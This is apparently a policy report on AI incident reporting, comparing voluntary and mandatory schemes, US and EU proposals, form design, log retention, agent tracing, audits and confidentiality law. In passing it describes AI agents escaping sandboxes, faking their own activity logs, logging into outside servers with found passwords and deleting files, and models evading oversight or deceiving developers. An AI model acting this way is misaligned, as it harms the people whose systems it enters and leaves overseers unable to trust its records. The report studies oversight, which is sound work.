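In December 2007 Congress used a spending act to order the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to write a mandatory reporting rule, which the agency finished in September 2009. Facilities began collecting data in January 2010, and most filed their first reports by the end of September 2011. The rule generally applied to facilities emitting at least 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide or its equivalent a year, and it prescribed how each industry should calculate its emissions.

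In January 2012 the EPA published the 2010 emissions of more than 6,700 facilities, searchable by facility name. The facility count isn't directly comparable with the 200 or so voluntary reports, because one company may own many facilities. The agency could now compare individual refineries, and it estimated that the programme covered most of the country's emissions.

The first compulsory reports came about 17 years after the first year of voluntary data, but less than four years after Congress ordered them. Most of the delay seems to have been political rather than technical.

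The EPA drew on methods that voluntary registries had developed. California went further when it made reporting compulsory under a 2006 climate law. The law required officials to use the standards of the state's voluntary registry where feasible, and it guaranteed that companies that joined the registry before the end of 2006 would not have to change their reporting significantly. This gave companies a reason to volunteer early, and the White House accord offers no similar incentive.

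A compulsory scheme can also be reversed. In September 2025 the EPA proposed ending the duty to report greenhouse gas emissions for most types of facility. It could do this without Congress because the details were in its own rule. A federal AI reporting protocol that rested only on an executive decision would be at least as easy to undo.

### Does it help to start voluntarily?

Supporters of starting with voluntary reporting argue that it helps officials learn what to ask, builds trust with companies and costs less than compulsion. If they are right, a later mandatory scheme should be better designed and meet less resistance.

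The argument about learning is the strongest of these, because badly defined questions produce useless answers even from honest companies. *Information is Power* (2026), by ARI, an advocacy group that wants mandatory reporting of data centres' electricity use, notes that published estimates of the energy used by one chatbot query range from 0.24 to 3 watt-hours, depending on the method. If a compulsory form left "energy per query" undefined, companies' answers could vary just as widely, and a pilot would probably reveal the problem within a few weeks.

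An agency can learn from volunteers only about companies like them. Developers that keep poor records are less likely to join a pilot and most likely to find the final form impossible to complete. Voluntary inquiries have a similar limit. GovAI says the investigations that followed some of the 2026 incidents produced concrete lessons, but that their narrow scope left important questions unanswered.

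Whether a voluntary pilot is worthwhile also depends on the size of the industry. A pilot with 196 companies makes sense before a survey with 1,400 respondents because it can prevent many bad answers. If there are only about ten leading AI developers, a pilot with six volunteers would cover most of them. An agency could instead require all ten to complete a trial form, and agree not to publish the first year's answers or penalise mistakes in them. It would then also learn from companies that were reluctant to take part.

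Data centre developers in Texas failed to answer state surveys about water, according to TPR's *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking* (2026). Then, in August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott paused approvals for large new data centres to connect to the grid until the state completed an audit. The audit form had more than 250 questions, including some about finances and ownership that an energy researcher called very intrusive. Even so, 95% of projects answered, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026).

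ERCOT, the body that runs the state's grid, had promised to keep individual answers confidential. It then asked the developers of more than 400 projects for permission to publish theirs, but by 3 December the developers of only six had said they were willing. ERCOT thought developers might be worried about revealing exact locations, so it offered to publish only the county. They may also be reluctant because the state will not name the projects whose developers refuse, so a developer that agrees invites criticism that its competitors can avoid by refusing.

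The developers answered because they wanted a grid connection, and months of goodwill had little effect. Six volunteers also provide very little information about the other 400 projects.

AI developers can also face embarrassment for reporting voluntarily. Anthropic itself reported the visa applications, and the task force responded with a public warning about delayed notification. Mandatory reporting spreads the embarrassment more evenly because every company has to report. A voluntary scheme can build trust only if officials treat the first companies to come forward noticeably better than those that don't.

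Cost is a fairly weak argument against mandatory reporting. EIA's estimate for its national survey works out at about $830 per response, which is trivial for a company that runs a data centre. An agency may also spend less on a compulsory survey because it has to follow up with fewer people, as the Census Bureau found with households. Incident reports cost more to prepare, mainly because lawyers have to read them, but companies need lawyers for voluntary reports too.

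A compulsory scheme does a lot of damage when it fails, as the cryptocurrency survey showed. But EIA's mistake was to skip the usual public comment period. It could have consulted the miners first and still required them to answer, so the survey's failure is a weak reason to make the first round voluntary.

The most serious objection to a voluntary start is that it may postpone a law indefinitely. In 2000 the economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett published a model in which companies restrain themselves just enough that their critics no longer find it worthwhile to lobby for regulation. They also found that American companies cut toxic emissions more where growing membership of conservation groups made regulation more likely. They concluded that under some conditions both sides are better off without the political fight. With data collection, though, the public may lose more,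 because companies can satisfy their critics with a few impressive disclosures that do not add up to a usable data set.

Some members of Congress now want mandatory reporting instead of voluntary schemes. A 2024 Senate bill on AI's environmental effects would have had NIST design a voluntary reporting system for companies. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026), the 2026 version would require annual reports from AI data centres above 50 megawatts and let the EPA penalise operators whose reports were more than six months late. The bill was still in committee when the article appeared in late November.

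An agency can reduce the risk of delay by announcing when the voluntary stage will end. EIA did this in April, and it proposed its national survey within two months of the date it had set for finishing the pilots. It already had the power to compel answers, so it did not need to wait for Congress. The White House has set dates for hiring auditors but none for making incident reports compulsory, and the companies have little reason to press for faster action.

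### The Frontier Model Forum's case for keeping some signals voluntary

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In a May 2026 issue brief, the Forum accepted that governments may require formal reports of serious incidents, but argued that near misses and other early warnings usually belong in voluntary channels. It wants both systems to be permanent, so the voluntary one would not be a trial for the compulsory one.

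The Forum argues that companies share early warnings because they expect to learn something in return, and that they will share less if a regulator might punish them for it. It adds that broad definitions would give officials too many minor reports, while vague ones would lead each company to report different things. It also warns against rules that could require companies to report just because they take part in an information-sharing group.

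In March 2025 the Forum's members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities in their models, threats to them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security, such as improving safeguards or planning for incidents. The Forum describes the first year's results as promising and credits the agreement with concrete safety improvements, though its brief gives no count of what members shared.

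Accident investigators in other industries make much the same argument about candour, and it is sound but incomplete. So far the Forum's members have shared this information with each other, and the Forum is only exploring how to share some of it with governments. A purely voluntary channel could therefore leave officials knowing less about a company's near misses than its competitors do.

The Forum's members would also be the main companies bound by a compulsory system, so they would benefit if its definition were narrow. But a definition can be broad and still precise, such as one covering every unauthorised action on an outsider's computer. Requiring companies to report only the number of near misses, and leaving the detailed accounts to voluntary channels, would address most of the Forum's argument, because a count would reveal little that a rival or a plaintiff could use.

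### The federal proposals

Three proposals for a national duty to report incidents were circulating in Washington by late 2026. All would send the reports to the Commerce Department, but they differ on who must file and what happens to the state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Incident Reporting Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Representatives Obernolte (Republican) and Trahan (Democrat) | Representative Moran (Republican) | None yet |
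| Who reports | Any developer that trains a model above 10^26 operations | Developers of advanced AI systems | Only the largest developers, and the outside evaluators that review them |
| What they report | Four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which need no harm | Attempts to evade oversight or safeguards, unauthorised access to model weights, and weapons, cyber and other public-safety threats | Major safety incidents; evaluators report imminent risks |
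| Deadline | 72 hours | 7 days after discovery | 72 hours for evaluators |
| Effect on state reporting duties | Overrides them | No override reported | Overrides some of them |
| Status | Introduced 23 July 2026 | Introduced 25 June 2026 | Shared privately with members of Congress |

The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report much more than the state laws it would replace. They would have to report unauthorised access to model weights, a model deceiving its developer outside a test designed to elicit deception, and loss of control of a model, even if nobody was hurt. The Hugging Face breach would almost certainly have qualified as a loss of control. But the bill requires little detail beyond the date, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. It gives officials no power to demand documents afterwards, so they would depend heavily on what the developer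 chose to add.

The federal proposal would override the incident-reporting, transparency and audit rules in California, New York and Illinois, while leaving states free to regulate how people use AI. Courts often strike down only the unconstitutional part of a statute and keep the rest. If a court found that some of the federal disclosure duties unconstitutionally compelled speech, it might strike them down but keep the clause blocking the state laws, and developers would then have to disclose less than they do now. Congress could prevent this by adding a sentence that makes the override depend on the federal duties remaining in force.

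Representative Nathaniel Moran's bill deals only with incidents, which he hopes will make it easier to pass than a wider AI law. According to PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026), the Commerce Department would have to inform Congress of the most serious threats within 48 hours. The bill covers models that attempt to evade human oversight, which could include failed attempts and therefore some near misses. A developer that runs thousands of tests might have a great many of these to report.

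PYMNTS mentions no clause in Moran's bill that would override state law. Without one, state duties would generally remain, and a developer might have to report the same event to Commerce within seven days, to New York within 72 hours and to California within 15 days. California's emergency office can already reduce this duplication by accepting compliance with an equivalent federal standard. If other states did the same, companies could file one report without Congress having to override state law.

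Anthropic's draft would apply to fewer companies. The policy framework behind it covers only companies that develop very large models and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an AI research budget above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The spending test would cover a well-funded laboratory with no product to sell, which the revenue threshold in the state laws misses.

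The draft would also override some state laws on incident reporting. If the override applied to every developer, a smaller company with a frontier model would lose its state duty to report and gain no federal one. Anthropic might understandably want to follow one set of rules instead of several, as the draft would allow, but Congress would need to check that the change left no gaps in the data.

None of these proposals was close to becoming law. In early November Delo described the incident-reporting bill and a wider bill on frontier models as stalled. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January must start again. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, a podcast episode arguing for stronger AI laws, Wiblin says Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, with at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate.

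Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto by President Trump would take 67 there and 290 in the House. Wiblin sees some signs that mandatory incident reporting could attract majorities of that size, though he is less sure of this than of support for protecting model weights from theft. He suggests putting AI measures into bills that Congress must pass anyway. Greenhouse gas reporting became mandatory in much this way, through a few lines in a spending act that the president was unlikely to veto over a reporting rule.

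## Forms, records and outside checks

Where reporting is compulsory, officials will learn about most incidents from the forms companies fill in. Even a strong legal duty to report can produce poor information if the form is badly designed. For example, two developers can interpret the same question differently and both obey the law, but officials cannot then compare their answers.

In *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) compared two public databases of AI incidents that accept reports from anyone. They found only six fields in common: an ID number, a title, a description, the date, the developer and the organisation using the system. The field for the people harmed was in one database and the fields for country and industry were in the other, so a researcher couldn't combine them to find out, for example, how often AI harms patients in each country.

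### Questions that everyone reads the same way

Even simple facts need defined terms. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the European Commission's form has fields for the start, end and detection dates of an incident but does not formally define them. The end could be the day engineers fixed the system or the day the harm stopped, which may be months apart if an agent has leaked customers' records. The template proposed by Sidhu and colleagues uses the day the system returned to normal. This leaves out any harm that continues afterwards, but every company would use the same definition.

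What counts as one incident also needs a definition. Anthropic's model submitted 20 visa applications, which could count as one incident or 20. The AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) lets a company cover several similar incidents in one report if they happen close together, so the number of reports may be well below the number of incidents. A field for the number of occurrences would solve most of this problem.

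Tick-box categories are easy to count, while free text can capture what the form's designers did not foresee. The template uses both for causes. The company describes the suspected factors in its own words and ticks boxes such as "data issue", "deployment context" or "unknown". However, lists of categories can quickly go out of date. The template's boxes for a system's intended use include facial recognition, hiring and medical diagnosis but not software agents or safety testing, so a company would probably have to tick "other" for the break-in at Hugging Face. When many reports are marked "other", officials can add a category and use the free text to reclassify old reports so that the figures stay comparable.

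A required field is useful only if the company can fill it in by the deadline, because otherwise it will delay the report or guess. The template requires the dates, the model's name and version, the type of harm and the suspected causes. The model's architecture, the number of people affected and the economic damage are optional, and the company can add them in a later report.

Forms also need to let companies answer "unknown", because a blank for the number of people affected could mean that nobody was affected, that the company doesn't know, or that it would rather not say. On the template, companies must mark each date and the numbers affected as known, estimated or unknown. Under the EU code, they should similarly record which information they don't yet have. A company could abuse this by marking everything unknown, so companies should have to explain any remaining gaps in the final report.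 "Unknown" answers can also be informative, since a developer that often can't say when its incidents began probably has poor monitoring.

Statistical agencies usually test a draft form by watching people fill it in and asking how they understood each question. Because there are only about ten leading developers, an AI office could also give all of them the same written account of an invented incident and ask them to report it on the form. If six reported one event and four reported 20, the office would learn that its counting rule was unclear before collecting real data.

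### Four sets of fields

| Subject | California SB 53 | European Commission, general-purpose models | OECD common framework | Sidhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | One date | Start and end, or best estimates | Timeline of the incident | Start, detection and end, each known, estimated or unknown |
| System | Only whether the incident involved internal use | The model, and material showing its part in the incident | How people were using it, its autonomy, and other systems involved | Name, version and intended use; technical detail optional |
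| Harm | No separate field | The harm and who suffered it | Types of harm, severity, and groups such as children or businesses | Types of harm and who suffered it; numbers optional |
| Cause | No separate field | Chain of events first, root cause later | Direct or contributing cause, with set categories | Suspected factors, in words and tick boxes |
| Later reports | Optional amendment | Every four weeks until resolved, then a final report | Seeks detailed causes from the outset | Follow-up and final reports under one ID number |

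California's form also requires the reasons the incident qualifies and a short, plain description. The law sets only the minimum contents, so the Office of Emergency Services could add fields. But the law does not currently require a developer to name the model, so if three companies reported trouble with the same one, officials might not notice unless the descriptions named it.

The Commission published its template for the most powerful general-purpose models on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* (2025). It is much fuller, and it also covers what the company has done in response and what it recommends the authorities do. The law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* suggests that the template lacks a clear field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. Without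 one, someone counting reports could mistake an update for a new incident.

The OECD's framework has 29 criteria and is probably the best of the four for research. It distinguishes between overreliance on a system, deliberate misuse and human error, for instance. But a company rarely knows the cause in the first few days, so a form this detailed suits a final report better than a first notice.

### One invented incident, reported twice

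Suppose that on 9 March 2027 a developer discovers that a coding agent used by its engineers has logged in to a supplier's server with a password it found in a shared folder. The developer treats this as a serious cybersecurity breach, which the EU code gives it five days to report. The table shows shortened versions of its first and final reports, using fields from the template.

| Field | First notice, 13 March | Final report, 14 May |
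|---|---|---|
| Incident ID | Blank; the agency assigns 27-014 | 27-014 |
| Start date | 3 March (estimated) | 27 February (known) |
| Detection date | 9 March (known) | 9 March (known) |
| End date | Unknown | 2 April (known) |
| What the system did | Logged in to a supplier's server and deleted files | Logged in to servers at three companies and deleted files at one |
| Companies affected | 1 (estimated) | 3 (known) |
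| Economic damage | Unknown | $40,000 (estimated) |
| Suspected factors | Model issue | Deployment context; organisational context |
| Explanation | The agent ignored an instruction to stay in its own workspace | A software update had removed that instruction, and nobody had cleared old passwords from the folder |

The first notice is useful even though much of it is wrong or missing. Officials can use it to warn other companies that share passwords with the developer and to tell the developer to keep its logs. If they had insisted on a complete account, they would have heard nothing for 66 days.

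If they had accepted the first notice and closed the file, they would have recorded a disobedient model as the cause and counted one victim. The actual cause was a faulty update, which calls for a different remedy. They would also have recorded six days from start to detection instead of ten.

Under the code, the company would have owed an intermediate report by 10 April if the incident had still been unresolved. The final report is due within 60 days of resolution, which in this case means by 1 June. In California a developer "may" amend its report when it learns more but doesn't have to, so a mistaken first version can stay on file permanently. The state could require a final report, or at least a statement that nothing has changed.

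An agency should keep both the first notice and the final report. If comparing them showed that companies had changed the suspected cause in half of their final reports, the agency would know not to use first notices for its published figures on causes.

### Detecting the event

A company can report only the incidents it knows about. Sidhu and colleagues describe how developers look for them in several layers. Fast automated filters check a model's inputs and outputs. Slower, more thorough programs examine what the filters flag, and other programs periodically search the stored logs for patterns that the first two missed. Staff then have to sort real incidents from false alarms.

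These layers miss many incidents. In a study of generative AI cloud services by Yan and colleagues (2025), cited by Sidhu and colleagues, automated monitors reported 61.7% of incidents and people reported the other 38.3%. The monitors' share of all incidents may be lower, because the study could count only incidents that somebody noticed. For example, if monitors found 617 of 1,000 known incidents and another 200 went unnoticed, their share would be 617 of 1,200, or about 51%.

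The study covered service failures, not agents acting without permission. Customers complain quickly when a service stops working, but few people would recognise a false police tip as the work of an AI. Human reports may therefore be a weaker backup for incidents involving unauthorised agent actions than the 38.3% suggests.

The monitoring itself can fail unnoticed. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic disclosed that month an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the automated filters that flag dangerous requests. The gap led the company to revise its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. If officials had asked during those months how many dangerous requests had got past the filter, the company could have honestly reported a number that was too low.

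Sidhu and colleagues propose that companies set a target for the average time to detect an incident, with an outside audit as one possible response if they miss it. Their guidelines cover only models already released to customers, but the incidents at Hugging Face, the State Department and the Philadelphia police all began in tests, so a monitoring rule would have to cover tests as well.

### Keeping the logs

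A chatbot's mistake may involve a single question and answer, but an agent can take hundreds of steps, using different tools and passing work to other agents, so investigators need a record of the whole sequence. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts to work out what a report on an attacked agent should contain. Their list includes the agent's messages, its level of autonomy, the tools it used, what it read from and wrote to memory, and the tasks it delegated. The memory records matter because an attacker can plant an instruction in the agent's memory long before the agent acts on it.

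The EU AI Act requires companies to keep logs from high-risk systems for at least six months, but it does not specify fields for tool use, memory or delegation. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that six months may be too short for an attack that builds up slowly. In the case of Anthropic's visa applications, the model submitted the first one in May and the company disclosed them in October. Logs kept for only six months would have started to expire in November.

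The EU code requires companies to keep information about serious incidents for at least five years. This applies to information a company has gathered about an incident, so it may not require them to keep raw logs that nobody has yet connected to one.

Keeping everything for years would be expensive and create a large store of private conversations that someone could steal. Sidhu and colleagues note that researchers have recovered sensitive details even from data that companies had tried to anonymise. A reasonable compromise would be to delete conversations fairly soon but keep records of an agent's actions on other computers for several years, since those records are smaller and usually less personal.

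Companies also need to store logs where an agent can't alter them. In the Hugging Face breach, agents faked parts of their own activity logs. Even genuine logs can show events in the wrong order if the clocks on different machines disagree.

### Tracing an agent to its developer

Hugging Face stopped the attack on its systems days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible. Until someone links an attack to a developer's agents, the victim doesn't know whom to ask for logs and the developer doesn't know it has anything to report.

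Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the published safety frameworks of 11 developers and found that only Microsoft's and NVIDIA's explicitly covered tracing a model's outputs after release. NVIDIA's method is a watermark, a hidden signal in what the model generates. It could help identify a fake image but probably not an agent that has logged in to a server.

A developer can attach a digital signature to each web request its agents make, and the receiving site checks the signature against a key the developer has published. This works well for an agent that behaves normally, but one that has escaped its sandbox may reach the internet by another route and send no signature. The developer can therefore also record every connection that leaves its network, so that a victim who supplies an internet address and a time can ask the developer to check for a match. Neither method helps much with a model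 that anyone can download and run, because the original developer may have no record of its use.

### Checking a false or empty report

SB 53 prohibits a frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models, or about how it manages that risk. The rule exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. It is of limited use against poor incident reporting, because a false date in a report may not count as a statement about catastrophic risk, and a company that files no report has made no statement.

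A legislature could fix the second problem by requiring companies to file a signed return every quarter, even if they have no incidents to report. An executive who signs a return reporting zero incidents takes a personal risk if the company's logs contain ten. A company that barely looked for incidents could still claim good faith, so the return should also describe what the company monitored.

Someone then has to check the logs. An early version of SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to the California State Assembly, but the final act has no audit duty. Illinois will require audits of large frontier developers from 2028. An auditor can test whether a company reports its incidents by examining a random sample of agent runs, but this method is weak when incidents are rare. If a share *p* of runs contain an unreported incident, the chance of finding none in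 a sample of 300 is:

(1 − p)^300

If 1% of runs contain an unreported incident, an auditor who checks 300 runs at random has about a 5% chance of finding none. An auditor who finds none can therefore be fairly confident only that the rate is below 1%, which still allows for almost 1,000 unreported incidents in 100,000 runs. Auditors would do better to concentrate on runs where trouble is more likely, such as those in which an agent contacted an outside system or staff dismissed an alert.

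Investigators start from a known event, so they don't have this problem, but they need access. The Office of Emergency Services must review each incident report from a developer, but SB 53 gives it no express power to demand the underlying logs. The European Commission can demand documents and examine a model itself, although GovAI notes that EU rules do not require an independent outside investigation after an incident. METR investigated the Hugging Face breach because OpenAI agreed. By contrast, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, can subpoena records without the airline's consent.

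Employees may know about an incident that the company has left out of its reports. SB 53 prohibits developers from punishing certain staff who tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager about a violation of the act, or about a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who used it and report to directors every quarter.

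These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who happens to notice strange traffic from an agent might not be covered, and would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. That law protects staff who report a suspected violation, but many serious incidents fall outside SB 53's definition, so a company can leave them unreported without breaking the law.

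Victims and users are the remaining source of reports. California's portal accepts their reports in confidence, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, but the statutory fields call for information they are unlikely to have. Someone whose server was damaged by an agent, for example, is unlikely to know whether the developer was using the model internally, or why the event counts as a critical safety incident. Cal OES must also review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. A short separate form that asks what happened, when, and why the person suspects an AI would probably produce more useful reports.

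The EU code puts more of the work on companies, which must make it easy for users and others to report serious incidents and must look for such incidents in police reports, news stories, social media and incident databases. Officials should not treat public reports as representative, because Agarwal and Nene found that four named people had submitted about half of the incidents in one public database.

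### METR's correction of Anthropic's risk report

An outside reviewer with enough access can also catch honest mistakes in a report. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its internal research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR reviewed the report in November and concluded that Anthropic had understated the acceleration.

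METR also published its own assessment that month, based partly on internal data. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with research. This figure does not directly contradict Anthropic's, because the company was comparing research with and without AI, while METR was comparing two periods. METR's assessment also described the position in October, so some of the difference may be real change since the summer. But METR's criticism was of the August report itself, so timing is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

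METR (2026) had also found problems with the previous edition's section on automated research. It published two reviews, one of the text as it stood in April and one that allowed for changes Anthropic was expected to make. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) still criticised the survey evidence, because people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It also argued that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI research could accelerate substantially before it is fully automated.

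These corrections were possible because METR could see nonpublic material and was free to publish its disagreement. California's Office of Emergency Services is in a much weaker position because it receives a summary of the developer's own assessment, without the underlying data to check it against.

The arrangement still depends on the company's consent. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it thought publication could help other developers move faster. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the main point. A company that disliked a reviewer's conclusions could also choose a more lenient reviewer next time. A law could address both problems by letting the regulator approve the reviewer and see the unredacted evidence.

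### GovAI's seven recommendations and who would read the reports

GovAI makes seven recommendations for improving the American and European reporting rules. The table's estimates of where the main burden would fall do not come from GovAI.

| Recommendation | Main cost |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | Officials' time, if every near miss needs its own report |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | Much more monitoring by developers |
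| Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | Scarce expert investigators |
| Require more reliable ways to trace agents | Engineering work for developers and for websites that check signatures |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | Storage, and some risk to users' privacy |
| Test safe harbours for early, candid reports | Some loss of power to punish |
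| Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons | Repeated follow-up by officials |

The rule on preserving data should probably come first. It is fairly cheap, and without it investigators may have nothing to examine when they carry out the third recommendation.

The most expensive item for government is likely to be investigation. Developers disclosed or probably had about 80 unauthorised actions by agents in the four months to October 2026, on the count mentioned earlier, which is 240 a year. Suppose an official needs half a day to read each short notice and decide what to do with it, and the ten worst cases each need four investigators for 60 working days:

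240 × 0.5 = 120 days

10 × 4 × 60 = 2,400 days

At 220 working days a year, reading the notices would take about half of one person's time and the investigations would take about 11 people. Employing a dozen specialists would still cost little compared with a serious cyberattack.

If ten developers each reported 800 near misses a year, reading them all at the same speed would take 4,000 days, or 18 more people. Most of the reports would describe agents that a sandbox had stopped. That workload strengthens the case for collecting most near misses as totals and requiring a written account only when one reveals a new kind of failure.

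Staff may be harder to find than funding. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* concludes that California needs a stronger system for evaluating AI, and discusses how officials should sort the incident information they receive. One person who worked on the paper has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, while others have gone to Anthropic and OpenAI, which gives some idea of the competition for experts.

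An agency that can't read the reports it collects may be worse off than one that never asked for them. Companies would soon notice that nobody replied and put less effort into the next report. If a serious warning went unread, the government would also have to explain why it had not acted.

### One filing for several authorities

A developer may have to report the same incident to California, New York, Illinois and the EU, usually while the engineers who know what happened are still trying to contain it. Such requirements can multiply, as they have in cybersecurity. In 2023 the US Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal requirements to report cyber incidents, administered by 22 agencies.

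The three states could share a form fairly easily, because they define a critical safety incident identically. A developer could file within New York's 72 hours, and the portal could forward the report to the other two states. The EU's definition is different, so a form shared with the EU would need a single incident ID, a common section (dates, model, harm and what happened) and a short extra page for each authority.

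The EU has reduced some duplicate reporting. A company that builds an AI system on its own general-purpose model reports serious incidents involving that system to the AI Office instead of to national authorities, according to Pustozerova and colleagues. Banks and other financial firms already report major computer failures under a separate EU law. A&O Shearman explains that, under the Commission's draft guidance, they would file a second report under the AI Act only for incidents involving fundamental rights, such as discriminatory lending.

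That saves banks work, but if an AI system at a bank caused a major failure with no effect on fundamental rights, the report would go to financial supervisors and AI regulators might never see it. Forwarding the original report to AI regulators would avoid this without asking the bank to write anything more.

The European Commission's draft guidance (2025) is also meant to align EU incident monitoring with the OECD framework wherever possible. Shared field names would help even if governments never agree on a single portal, because a company could write one account and reuse most of it. Governments would still have to decide which authorities should see the whole report. A company may be willing to tell an emergency office something it would hesitate to tell a prosecutor, so if a portal forwards every report to every authority, the company's lawyers could remove details before it is submitted.

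## Confidentiality and protection for those who report

The most useful detail in the invented report about the coding agent is that nobody had cleared old passwords from a shared folder, because other developers could check their own folders the same day. But the supplier whose files the agent deleted could cite that detail in a negligence suit, a prosecutor could open an investigation because of it, and a competitor would learn something about how the company runs its agents.

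In 2019 a hacker stole data on about 100 million people from the bank Capital One, and the bank's lawyers hired the security firm Mandiant to find out how. A federal court later ordered the bank to give Mandiant's report to customers who were suing it. The scholars Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed people who respond to such breaches and found that lawyers often tell investigators to leave recommendations out of their reports, or to write no report at all.

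AI companies may be doing something similar. A note from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, suggests that product liability could make it harder for software companies to collect incident reports. Many collect user complaints and bug reports instead, which serve some of the same purposes without using the word "harm". A regulator that asked such a company for its incident reports might therefore receive very few.

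### Five protections

*Anonymity* means whoever receives a report does not know who sent it. Under *confidentiality*, the recipient knows but must limit who else finds out. An *exemption from public-records law* lets an agency refuse when a journalist or competitor asks for the report, but the agency may still pass it to other officials. A *bar on use* stops a court or regulator from relying on the report as evidence, though anyone may prove the same facts with other evidence. With *reduced penalties*, the authorities can use the report but impose a smaller sanction, or none, for the conduct it reveals.

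Safe harbours are rules that limit the legal consequences of what someone reports. Only a bar on using the reported information and reduced penalties qualify, and the AI laws offer very little of either.

| Protection | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymity for the developer | No | No | No |
| Confidentiality | Partial: the state may share incident reports with other public bodies | Partial, on similar terms | Authorities must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
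| Exemption from public-records law | Yes | Yes | No blanket exemption, but the Commission can withhold commercially sensitive documents unless the public interest outweighs this |
| Bar on use | No | No | No |
| Reduced penalties for reporting | No | No | Partial: for high-risk systems, national authorities may take self-reporting into account when they set a fine |

California law, according to the text at Counsel Stack, lets the attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies. Before sharing a report, they must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and cybersecurity. Access is most restricted for the summaries of risk from internal use, which only staff with a specific need may see.

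New York's rules create more legal risk for companies that report. The office that receives the reports must consider passing them to the attorney general, who can sue for penalties, according to a summary of the act by IRMI, an insurance publisher. In doing so, the office may take trade secrets into account but does not have to. The 72-hour reporting deadline can also start as soon as a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred, so first reports will contain guesses, some of them wrong and embarrassing.

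The exemption from public-records law doesn't keep those guesses out of court, because someone who sues the developer can ask for its copy. The New York act gives victims no right to sue over a missing report, but it doesn't change their existing rights, so they can still sue over the harm.

### When a voluntary report becomes compulsory

A state's exemption does not bind a federal agency that receives a copy of the report. The agency must apply the federal Freedom of Information Act, under which anyone can request government records. The act's fourth exemption covers "privileged or confidential" commercial or financial information supplied by someone outside government. For nearly three decades, the meaning of "confidential" depended on whether the government had required the supplier to provide the information.

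In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), the federal appeals court in Washington held that information a company volunteers to the government is confidential if the company would not customarily release it to the public. The case concerned candid reports on problems at nuclear plants, written by an institute that American nuclear utilities set up after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The institute gave copies to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on condition that the commission did not publish them. A campaign group requested the reports, and the court let the commission withhold them.

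Compelled information had to pass an older, stricter test from *National Parks v. Morton* (1974). To withhold it, the agency generally had to show that release would probably cause substantial competitive harm or make such information harder to get in future. The court gave volunteers more protection because, unlike companies under a legal duty to report, they can stop sending reports if those reports become public.

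Under those rules, reports that developers were required to submit had weaker protection from disclosure than reports they volunteered. Suppose a developer had told a federal agency how its agent escaped from a sandbox. If the developer had volunteered the account, the agency could have withheld it from the public simply because developers don't normally publish such things. If a regulation had required the account, the agency would probably have had to show that rivals could exploit it, and courts did not count embarrassment as competitive harm.

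The Supreme Court removed most of this difference in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop took in food stamps. The Court held that commercial information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. The agency no longer has to show substantial competitive harm, and the test is the same whether or not the information was compulsory. The Court left open whether information can be confidential without an assurance of privacy, so an agency making a scheme compulsory would be wise to write that assurance into the rule.

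Some uncertainty remains about which records agencies can withhold. A 2016 amendment lets them withhold a record only if they reasonably foresee harm to an interest that the exemption protects, and judges have disagreed about how much this requirement adds when the information is commercial. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. also held in 2023 that information is not "commercial" merely because its release could hurt a business. A description of how an AI agent sent the police a false tip might therefore not count as commercial, although an account of the model's training probably would.

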